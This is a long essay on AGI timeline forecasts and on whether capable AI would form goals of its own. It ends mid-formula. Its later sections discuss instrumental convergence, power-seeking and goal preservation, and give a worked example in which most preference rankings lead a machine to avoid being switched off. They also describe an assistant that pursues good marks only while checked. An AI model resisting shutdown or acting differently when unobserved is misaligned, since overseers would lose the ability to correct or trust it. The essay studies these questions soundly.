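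The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, although 52.4% of the whole group thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI required only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it can't show how far opinion has moved since December 2024, when AI Impacts asked about machines that could do everything.

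### Who replies?

The most quoted result from AI Impacts is about harm. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance (10% in one version of the question) that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the median answer to the general version had risen from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. All of these respondents had published AI research, so they were not the outsiders Brooks had in mind, though people who dislike the result usually blame the sample.

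A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey, which only 15% of those invited took. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 15% is a normal or better response rate for a survey of this size, and that another large survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts paid people about $50 each, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients wouldn't have known that the survey asked about extinction. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so it's unlikely that many sceptics quit when they reached those questions. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else.

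The last of these points is the strongest, because campaigners can't have produced the 5% median if it stays the same without them. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since the question also covers disempowerment. People who worry about extinction may also worry about other things more than extinction. In the 2024 round, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

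This defence is mostly about risk, and bias could still affect the dates. Its size depends on how much the people who stayed away differ from those who replied:

error = share who did not reply × difference between the two groups

If the 85% who didn't take part in the 2023 survey would have put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 40% instead of 50%, the true average would be 8.5 points lower, and the date for a 50% chance should be four or five years later. Such a bias would matter less than whether respondents were asked to name a year or a probability. The bias might instead have made the date too late. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier and were 84% as likely as average to reply, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

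Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. These researchers know about unpublished results. Wladawsky-Berger reports that their bosses predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The researchers may also own shares whose value depends on such predictions.

### Are people who build AI good at forecasting it?

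Researchers can know how to train a neural network without knowing how long their field will take to solve its open problems. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Some of the shorter-term forecasts also look careless. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noticed that in 2022 researchers predicted at least one milestone was still years away when machines had already reached it.

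Most respondents have not studied when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. In 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought about it a lot, which means the other 92% answered from general impressions. AI Impacts reasonably uses the same figure to argue that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts told respondents to expect the whole questionnaire to take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". A date chosen in a minute or two reflects little of the respondent's expertise.

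Superforecasters, who have shown skill on questions settled within a year or so, are a useful check on the experts. Their date for AGI on the LEAP survey was only three years earlier than the experts', so the experts' lack of forecasting skill doesn't seem to have made much difference. But nobody has shown that skill on such short-term questions carries over to events decades away.

There is also less evidence in thousands of answers than the number suggests. An average of many guesses is accurate when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. They don't cancel if everybody has read the same news. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only

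n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023 are worth about five. Asking ten times as many would still give about five. (The 0.2 is an illustration, because nobody can measure the errors until HLMI arrives.) AI Impacts could report its 2023 average with a narrower margin of error than in 2022, but, as it says, this margin describes how well it knows what researchers think.

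News seems to influence the answers strongly. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same fourteen months, the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of only one year. Most of those tasks were already expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI in general much more than about the particular tasks it would have to do.

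Anyone who shortened their forecast after trying ChatGPT, and again because the 2023 survey showed similar views, counted the same evidence twice. Treating the surveys, LEAP and Metaculus as three separate confirmations is the same mistake, because all their forecasters can look at METR's chart. Experts add information when they interpret a result that outsiders would misread. AI Impacts could find out how much they add by asking respondents what they had seen in their own work that the public hadn't, and whether it had changed their forecasts.

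## How have past forecasts fared, and what follows from their failures?

Nobody can check the survey dates for AGI yet, because they are years or decades away. But people have been publishing dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some have passed. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which Brooks cited in 2014, analysed a collection of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine that could think about as well as a person.

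Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and the year for 50% when someone gave probabilities. He counted a survey as one prediction, however many people had answered it. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about superintelligence or about machines somewhat below human level. Such rules can change a date considerably. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that they could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people who use the two phrases probably mean much the same.

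The predictions varied so much that gaps of fifty years were common. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the range in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had placed AI about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

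MIRI quotes Bostrom's explanation of why forecasters often choose twenty years. Twenty years is near enough to attract attention, yet far enough away for a few unforeseen breakthroughs to happen first. It may also be about as long as forecasters have left in their careers, so being wrong would do them little harm. Bostrom added that the expected date had been receding by one year every year.

It can be reasonable to keep predicting that an event is about twenty years away. If the event has a fixed 3.4% chance of happening each year, then in any year before it happens, there is a 50% chance that it will happen within the next 20 years. But at that rate, the chance of waiting fifty years without seeing it is only 18%, so after such a wait a sensible person would begin to doubt the 3.4%. People who still say "twenty years" after half a century have revised their estimates too little.

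### Experts and everyone else

Brooks took from the study that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study had never compared experts with non-experts. Its spreadsheet had no column for expertise. One column marked predictions that rested on "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken this to mean that the predictor was an expert. The label covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who used a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks himself, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

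Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ, and the clustering is strongest among people who work on AGI. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to choose it as a career, so the clustering doesn't show that people in the field know something others don't.

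The collection also over-represents people with something exciting to announce. After removing duplicates, surveys and some unsuitable entries, AI Impacts compared the remaining 65 predictions with surveys of similar people, who tended to give dates about a decade later. Public statements may also have given the field's early years a worse reputation than they deserve. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, which is the median for the whole collection. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But in the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. Most researchers of the period seem to have been more careful than the boldest forecasters, who were badly wrong.

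Armstrong and Sotala expected poor predictions before they looked at the data. Experts do well at tasks that they repeat often and get quick feedback on, and people predicting when human-level AI will arrive don't get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved. (Alpöge released his proof fourteen years later.) Anyone who predicts AGI's arrival by extending a trend in computing power assumes that only effort and money are missing. In a follow-up, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including Dreyfus's and Kurzweil's, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than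 expert judgement.

### Shorter forecasts that have come due

Forecasters do get feedback on questions that someone can settle within a year or two, and here the mistakes go both ways.

Company executives were far too optimistic about self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions they made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by January 2026 none had come true, although some were seven years overdue. Some predictions about AI in 2025 were also wrong. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. That was also false. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so if Alpöge's proof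 is correct, AI helped to solve one within eleven months of the deadline.

Panels of forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

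The miss was real but smaller than it looks. As a reader of the institute's post noted, there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and two lucky answers would account for the difference between 33% and 20%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters as a group expected higher benchmark scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved. Planned Obsolescence's predictions, registered in December 2024, were also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, but much too pessimistic about how much money AI companies would make. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against progress in the 18 months to October 2026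 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts less, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. A reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 would explain part of the difference between his result and Epoch AI's, but they also scored different people on different questions.

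The same discount would have been useless for self-driving cars, where forecasts of "two years" have become at least eight. Brooks thinks such forecasts fail because research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change each move at their own speed, and people who see one move quickly assume the others will too. That explanation fits the cars and the programming problems, but not the AI companies' revenue, which came from deployment and still grew faster than expected.

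A wrong forecast about a benchmark also needn't change when someone expects AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires can expect scores to rise rapidly and AGI to arrive late.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was a month-by-month story of how AI might surpass people by the end of 2027, with enough numbers for other people to check. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one. The timetable was close to the median forecast of the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

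AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. If that pace had continued, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would have stretched to 49, moving the scenario's climax to about May 2029. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the team moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

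The 65% averages marks for very different things. One of the lowest was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project concedes that it set its estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its finding that AI made experienced programmers slower. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that this mark was low mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. The grader also said that company revenue was running ahead of the scenario, so giving revenue more weight would raise the figure above 65%.

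Even though progress was only about 65% as fast as it predicted, *AI 2027* did well for such an extreme forecast. A prediction of very fast change that is about 50% too fast is closer to the truth than a prediction of hardly any change. But the early part of the scenario was easier to get right. The later months depend on AI taking over most AI research, and the pace of progress before that point doesn't show that AI will do so.

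Kokotajlo's earlier record is one reason people took the scenario seriously. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like each year up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of another of the scenario's writers, judges that he got nearly all of it right. His mistakes included predicting that American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy would come two or three years later than they did. This is impressive, but people remember his post because it came true. Among hundreds of forecasts from 2021, a few would have looked good five years later even if nobody had any skill.

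Critics can also declare a forecast wrong too soon. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI might need, mostly by comparison with the brain and evolution, and calculated when someone could afford it. Her estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this twenty years too late, though it praises her assumptions about the growth of computing. But the 2050s haven't arrived, so her date so far conflicts only with newer forecasts, some of which may be wrong.

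### How has Brooks done?

Brooks is unusual among sceptics in having published dated predictions and reviewed them every year. On 1 January 2018 he made predictions about cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them each January until 2050. Most are dated "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, a few are dated "by" a given year, and some are marked "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

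He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread slowly and that home robots would remain primitive, at a time when many people thought him far too pessimistic. In several cases he was still too optimistic. For example, he said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

His best-known success in AI is partly luck, as he admits. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from work already published. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. But he had no idea that it would be language models. They are also a kind of deep learning, so counting them as something beyond it is generous.

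"No earlier than" predictions are easy to satisfy, because they come true even if the event never happens. Brooks also gave a latest date in two of his predictions, and in both he was right that the event would not happen quickly but too optimistic about when it would. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) recalls saying that a big city would ban human drivers and parked cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He counts the first date as correct and says the second is in "grave danger". He also expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space, no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. The first date held, but both companies offering such flights have stopped flying for now.

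The 2026 post leaves six dated predictions open in robotics and AI. Five give only a "no earlier than" date. The sixth is that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040, and he wrote "I hope!" next to it.

Brooks's easy predictions were still worth making, because they contradicted the dates executives were giving in 2018, and the executives were wrong. But if a robot fails to appear by 2028, that doesn't favor Brooks over someone who expected it in 2035, since both would have predicted its absence. His record also leaves out developments he never thought of predicting. His AI table has no entry for mathematics or programming, where machines have improved most.

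Brooks scores his own predictions, and his verdict on driverless taxis depends heavily on how he scores them. In 2018 he wrote that a taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would not exist in a major American city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He did not count it as a miss, because people at a control centre help the cars when they get stuck, and he invented a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing". In 2026 he relaxed the rule and let services like Waymo's count towards another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large cities before 2028. The change did not hurt that prediction, because Waymo expected to be in only ten by the end of 2026. The same relaxed rule would probably make the 2032 prediction a failure. His only remaining objection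 would be that Waymo's cars are fussier than human drivers about where they stop.

To his credit, all of this is on his website, where anyone can re-score it. He also left out a prediction he was tempted to make, of when Bitcoin would fall to $200. Its price in 2017 made no sense to him, so he decided he had no basis for predicting it.

Brooks was less careful in 2014, when he wrote on Robohub that it would take spectacular luck to get AI with a lizard's intentionality within thirty years, by 2044. Nobody can score this forecast, because he named no test for it. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction that an AI system with an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030. A mouse is presumably harder to match than a lizard, so if mouse-level AI was possible in the 2030s, lizard-level AI by 2044 should not have needed spectacular luck. Perhaps Brooks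 became more optimistic in those four years, did not mean 2030 as a serious estimate, or thinks an ongoing existence is easier to build than intentions.

### Does a record of failure mean a long wait?

Brooks cited the failed predictions as a reason not to worry. Sotala replied that not knowing when human-level AI will come also means not knowing that it is centuries away. MIRI added that reversing an unreliable forecast does not produce a reliable one.

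Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early. This gives Brooks a better argument: if forecasters are always wrong in the same direction, people can correct for it by expecting a later date than the forecasters give. But early predictions are the only mistakes that can show up so far, because a prediction that is too late can't be proven wrong until AGI arrives. In 1902, every dated prediction of heavier-than-air flight whose date had passed was also too early, and the Wright brothers flew the next year.

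The wait itself is still evidence, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for using it. Suppose that human-level AI has the same chance, p, of arriving in any year, and that nobody knows anything about p, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n years without success is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all the values of p. Dividing the average for n + m years by the average for n years gives the chance that m more years will pass without success:

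(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2014 it had gone 58 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/60 chance of success in the next year and a 59/259 chance, or about 23%, of no success in the next 200 years. By this rule, Brooks would have needed about 1,800 years of failure to be 90% sure of another 200.

That seems to clearly favor Sotala, but the rule has an absurd consequence. When n is zero, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so people at the Dartmouth workshop should have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 1957. If they had counted in months, they should have given it the same chance of arriving within a month.

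Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dealt with this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. His method starts from a more believable chance of success in the first year, f. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. Davidson thought that f should lie between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and preferred about 1/300, based on how often ambitious research programmes and very large technological changes have succeeded. These are the results for someone standing in 2014 and counting from 1956:

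| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2015 | AGI within 30 years | No AGI for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/60 | 34% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 1/158 | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 1/358 | 8% | 64% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,058 | 3% | 84% |

Davidson also considered counting research effort or computing instead of years. A year with ten times as many researchers is more like ten attempts than one, so growth in the field brings the expected date forward. Combining these versions, he gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

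The refinement helps Brooks a good deal. With Davidson's preferred starting point, 200 years without AGI becomes more likely than not, but that is still well short of the confidence implied by "centuries". To reach 90%, someone would have to start with a first-year chance of about 1 in 1,750. Choosing a number that low requires a firm belief that the problem is extremely hard, which someone with no idea of its difficulty wouldn't have.

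### Choosing where to start

Critics can object that the starting date is arbitrary, and under Laplace's rule it matters a great deal. If serious attempts began with the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, there were only two years of failure by 2014, and the rule gives a 25% chance of success in 2015, but counting every attempt to build a mechanical mind since antiquity brings the chance close to zero. Davidson's version is much less sensitive to the starting date. With f at 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 changes the chance for 2015 only from 1/358 to 1/302. However, the estimate then depends mostly on f, and people can reasonably disagree about which past inventions resemble AGI.

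Both rules also assume that AGI is possible. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 10% chance that people could never build it. Under Laplace's rule, 58 years of failure would raise that to 87%, because the rule makes early success so likely that impossibility becomes the best explanation for the wait. The chance of no AGI in the next 200 years would then be about 90%, which would support Brooks. With f at 1/300, the same 10% rises only to 12%, and including that doubt raises the chance of 200 more years without AGI from 64% to 68%. Laplace's rule is therefore a poor argument against Brooks, because a small initial doubt can make it support either man.

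Neither rule accounts for partial progress. Laplace's rule counts the years from 2014 to 2026 as twelve more failures, which raises the estimated chance of another 200 years without AGI from 23% to 26%. That increase makes little sense given that language models appeared in those years. The calculation is only a starting point, and forecasters have to adjust it for evidence about particular machines.

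People who know nothing about when AGI will arrive should spread their expectations over a very wide range, from a few years to several centuries. They can't be sure that it is far away. They can't be sure that it is near either, since even Laplace's rule, which makes early arrival look too likely, gave it only a one-in-three chance by 2044. Anyone more confident in either direction needs reasons that concern the problem itself. Brooks offered some, about hands, common sense and understanding people, and his claim about malevolent AI depends on whether they are right. Other people's failed predictions add very little support for it.

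## Would a more capable machine have goals of its own?

A reliable prediction of when general intelligence will arrive would not settle whether the machine would want anything. Brooks thought deep learning gives a machine no intent. Others have argued more broadly that no increase in ability would give it any, though their reasons differ and they don't all mean the same thing by "wanting".

### The case that ability brings no motives

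Searle argued that superintelligent computers would have no motivation of their own because they would not be conscious. In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, he wrote that they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). In his view, a machine can destroy people out of malice only if the malice is real, which requires consciousness.

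Searle's argument that a computer has no goals of its own rests on a distinction between things that exist whatever anybody thinks and things that exist only because somebody interprets them. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2. The machine passes through electrical states and produces a shape on a screen, but the shape is a number only because people read it as one. A computer's goals would likewise exist only because people interpreted the machine as having them. Searle accepted that a conscious programmer could build robots that kill everyone they recognise as human. He denied only that machines would set out to do it by themselves.

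Pinker's argument applies to conscious machines too. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal must come from elsewhere. He argues that people want to beat rivals and accumulate possessions because human reasoning is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. A designed machine might just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of a robot uprising to worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day carry off our cattle.

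The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun developed the point about evolution in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Even the simplest animals have an instinct to survive, because animals without one left few descendants. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun add that clever animals needn't be domineering. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, which suggests that testosterone matters more than brains. They also mention Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, as a sign that people can choose a robot's goals. (Many of Asimov's stories are about his rules producing results that nobody intended.)

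The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a love of power. But female elephants still run from lions and walk a long way to find water, and a machine might also need certain things whatever else it was doing. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, makes the related objection in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that even if evolution gave animals a survival instinct, that doesn't mean anything that didn't evolve will lack one. Birds evolved wings, and aeroplanes have them too, because wings are useful for flying. Turner grants Zador and LeCun that people choose an AI system's objective, so anyone who fears the system has to explain why that objective would lead it to seek power.

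### Which kind of wanting matters for harm?

Volition can mean conscious wanting, or it can mean goal-directed behaviour, which even a Roomba shows a little of. Searle's argument adds a third sense, which is having states that are about something without anyone to interpret them. Thirst is about water even if nobody else knows of it, but on Searle's account a shape on a screen is about nothing until somebody reads it.

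Searle denied machines both consciousness and states of this kind. Pinker, Zador and LeCun were mainly predicting behaviour. They expected that a clever machine would not act to gain power unless someone gave it a reason to. Their prediction could therefore be wrong even if Searle is right about every computer ever built.

Kasparov lost his match against Deep Blue whether or not Searle was right about the machine, and only its behaviour mattered to him as an opponent. MIRI likewise argues that people can take sensible precautions against bears without settling whether bears are conscious, though the answer affects how people ought to treat them.

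Harm doesn't require hostility either. MIRI's example is the fungus that causes chestnut blight, an invasive species that reached North America around 1900 and killed billions of American chestnut trees in about fifty years. The fungus had no hostility toward the trees and presumably felt nothing at all. MIRI suggests that people estimating the danger from AI should ask how often wild species treat humans as friends, and how often as obstacles or food, rather than how often clever humans are cruel.

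Chestnut blight shows that something can do enormous damage without ill will, but not that machines will compete with people for resources. The fungus spreads as far as it can because natural selection favoured fungi that did, and Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no such history. Unlike Deep Blue, which planned around its opponent's moves, the fungus can't work out what foresters are doing when they cut down infected trees. A system that can anticipate and plan around attempts to stop it is much harder to stop.

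### When does a system count as having a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test, based on prediction, for whether a thing has beliefs and goals. An observer can try to predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from what its designer built it to do. The observer can also assume that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, then see whether it does. Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance. It was the only practical one for Kasparov, who could hardly work through Deep Blue's code during a game but could assume that the machine knew the rules and was trying to win. On Dennett's view, a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and goals in the ordinary sense, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

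Critics reply that this counts too many things as agents. A thermostat would believe that the room is cold and want it to be warmer. Dennett himself joked that one could credit a lectern with believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. He answered that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern does not improve anyone's predictions, since everybody already expects it to stay put. Doing so helps very little with a Roomba, because the rule "circle until the noise drops" predicts its behaviour as well as saying that it wants clean carpets, but it helps a great deal with a chess program. On this view, agency is a matter of degree and depends on how many different obstacles a system can get around and how poorly simpler descriptions predict what it does.

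The intentional stance wouldn't have satisfied Searle, because a goal that exists for the convenience of an observer is what he called observer-relative. The stance is mostly good enough for judging danger, but in practice several goals can fit the same record of behaviour. An assistant that has always done what its users asked might have the goal of helping them, or of getting good marks from whoever checks its work. Both goals predict the same behaviour as long as somebody checks. The stance can therefore give people good reason to think that a system pursues some goal and still leave them wrong about which one.

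### Bad instructions instead of ill will

Bostrom, Russell and MIRI do not expect machines to become resentful. Bostrom's book makes no assumption about whether a superintelligence would be conscious or have what Searle would call real intentions. In its 2015 reply to Brooks and Searle, MIRI wrote that one of the main misunderstandings in the debate is the belief that people fear a "malevolent" AI. It quoted Russell's reply to Brooks, in which the worry is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a badly specified objective.

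Russell argues that if a system controls many things, and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extremes. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose a company tells a program to minimise its vans' delivery times and mentions nothing else. The program controls how fast the vans go, how long the drivers work and how close they pass to cyclists. If driving faster saves a second, the program will have them drive faster, because nothing in its objective counts against it.

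Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and that the machine could rewire brains but not work out what people meant. In his view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting aims and interpreting what a speaker intends, so a clever machine would not follow a request literally when the result was plainly not what the speaker wanted.

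Language models give him some support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) put one of Russell's examples to GPT-4o, in which a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad asked whether the model would consider this. The answer was no, because its aim would be to save lives, not to create unnecessary harm. The picture of a computer that takes every instruction literally now looks dated.

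But a machine can understand what people meant without having that as its goal. Confidence tricksters understand very well what their victims want, but don't aim to provide it. Pinker's own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something implies that a machine smart enough to know what people want may still not want it for them. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described one, which is useful, but its statement about what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act.

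Pinker's remark about testing is harder to answer, because engineers do improve machines in small steps and fix what goes wrong. This works well for faults that show up in tests, but less well if a machine behaves differently once it has more freedom than it had in testing.

### From almost any goal to the same means

Bostrom's argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with a superintelligence that wants only to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Pinker believes something close to this, but he concludes that there is no reason to expect hostile goals, while Bostrom concludes that nobody can count on friendly ones. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is, and Gallow notes that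 a machine trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want a tetrahedral planet.

The next part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Used as an argument for catastrophe, it has four steps:

1. A capable machine will choose its actions according to how well they serve some final goal.
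2. For a wide range of final goals, it would be useful to stay switched on, to keep the same goal, and to have more knowledge, computing power and money.
3. Many capable machines will therefore try to get these things.
4. They will go far enough to take control of the future away from people.

Money and computing power are clearly useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and better thinking as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. But Gallow warns that if "power" just means whatever helps an agent get what it wants at no cost, then power is useful by definition, and so are free birthday candles. Since nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard candles, being useful in this sense is not enough to show that a machine would pursue something.

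Bostrom goes directly from saying that these things are useful to predicting that machines will pursue them. Gallow and Thorstad both object to this inference. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his projects, but he isn't going to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has good reason not to acquire resources on the way.

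Thorstad thinks the claim that a power-seeking machine would cause a catastrophe needs a separate argument. He hopes to be paid every month, for example, which is a mild form of power-seeking, but he doesn't want to rule the world. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to value power so highly, or people so little, that it accepted the ruin of humanity in exchange for power.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational machine would protect its goals from change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require it. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This may be correct about rationality, but a machine that plans ahead compares possible futures by its present goal, and it will usually rate futures in which it still pursues that goal more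 highly. Gallow is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list but does find a tendency of this kind.

### A case with four outcomes

A small example shows how a machine without a survival instinct could still favour staying on. Suppose it has two buttons. The green one keeps it running and lets it choose any of three outcomes, A, B or C. The red one shuts it down for good, which is outcome D. Nobody knows which outcomes the machine prefers, so we treat every possible ranking of the four as equally likely.

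There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. D comes first in six of them. In the other 18, the machine's favourite is A, B or C, and it can get its favourite only by pressing green. Three in four of the rankings therefore favour green. If staying on gave the machine a choice of n outcomes, the share would be

n / (n + 1)

or 99% for 99 outcomes. The machine doesn't value its own existence in any of these rankings, except as a way of getting something else. This is why Zador and LeCun's argument about evolution can't by itself rule out a machine that resists being switched off. On the other hand, nobody in the example gets hurt.

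*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version. The paper describes the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move an agent between them. An optimal agent picks the actions that bring the most reward over time. The proof takes any set of rewards and considers the different ways of shuffling it among the states, so it does not need to assume that every set of rewards is equally likely. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another action offers, and the regions are suitably separate. Then at least as many of the shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other.

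They also give power a number. The power of a state is

(1 − γ) / γ × the average of (the best total reward obtainable from the state − the reward of the state itself)

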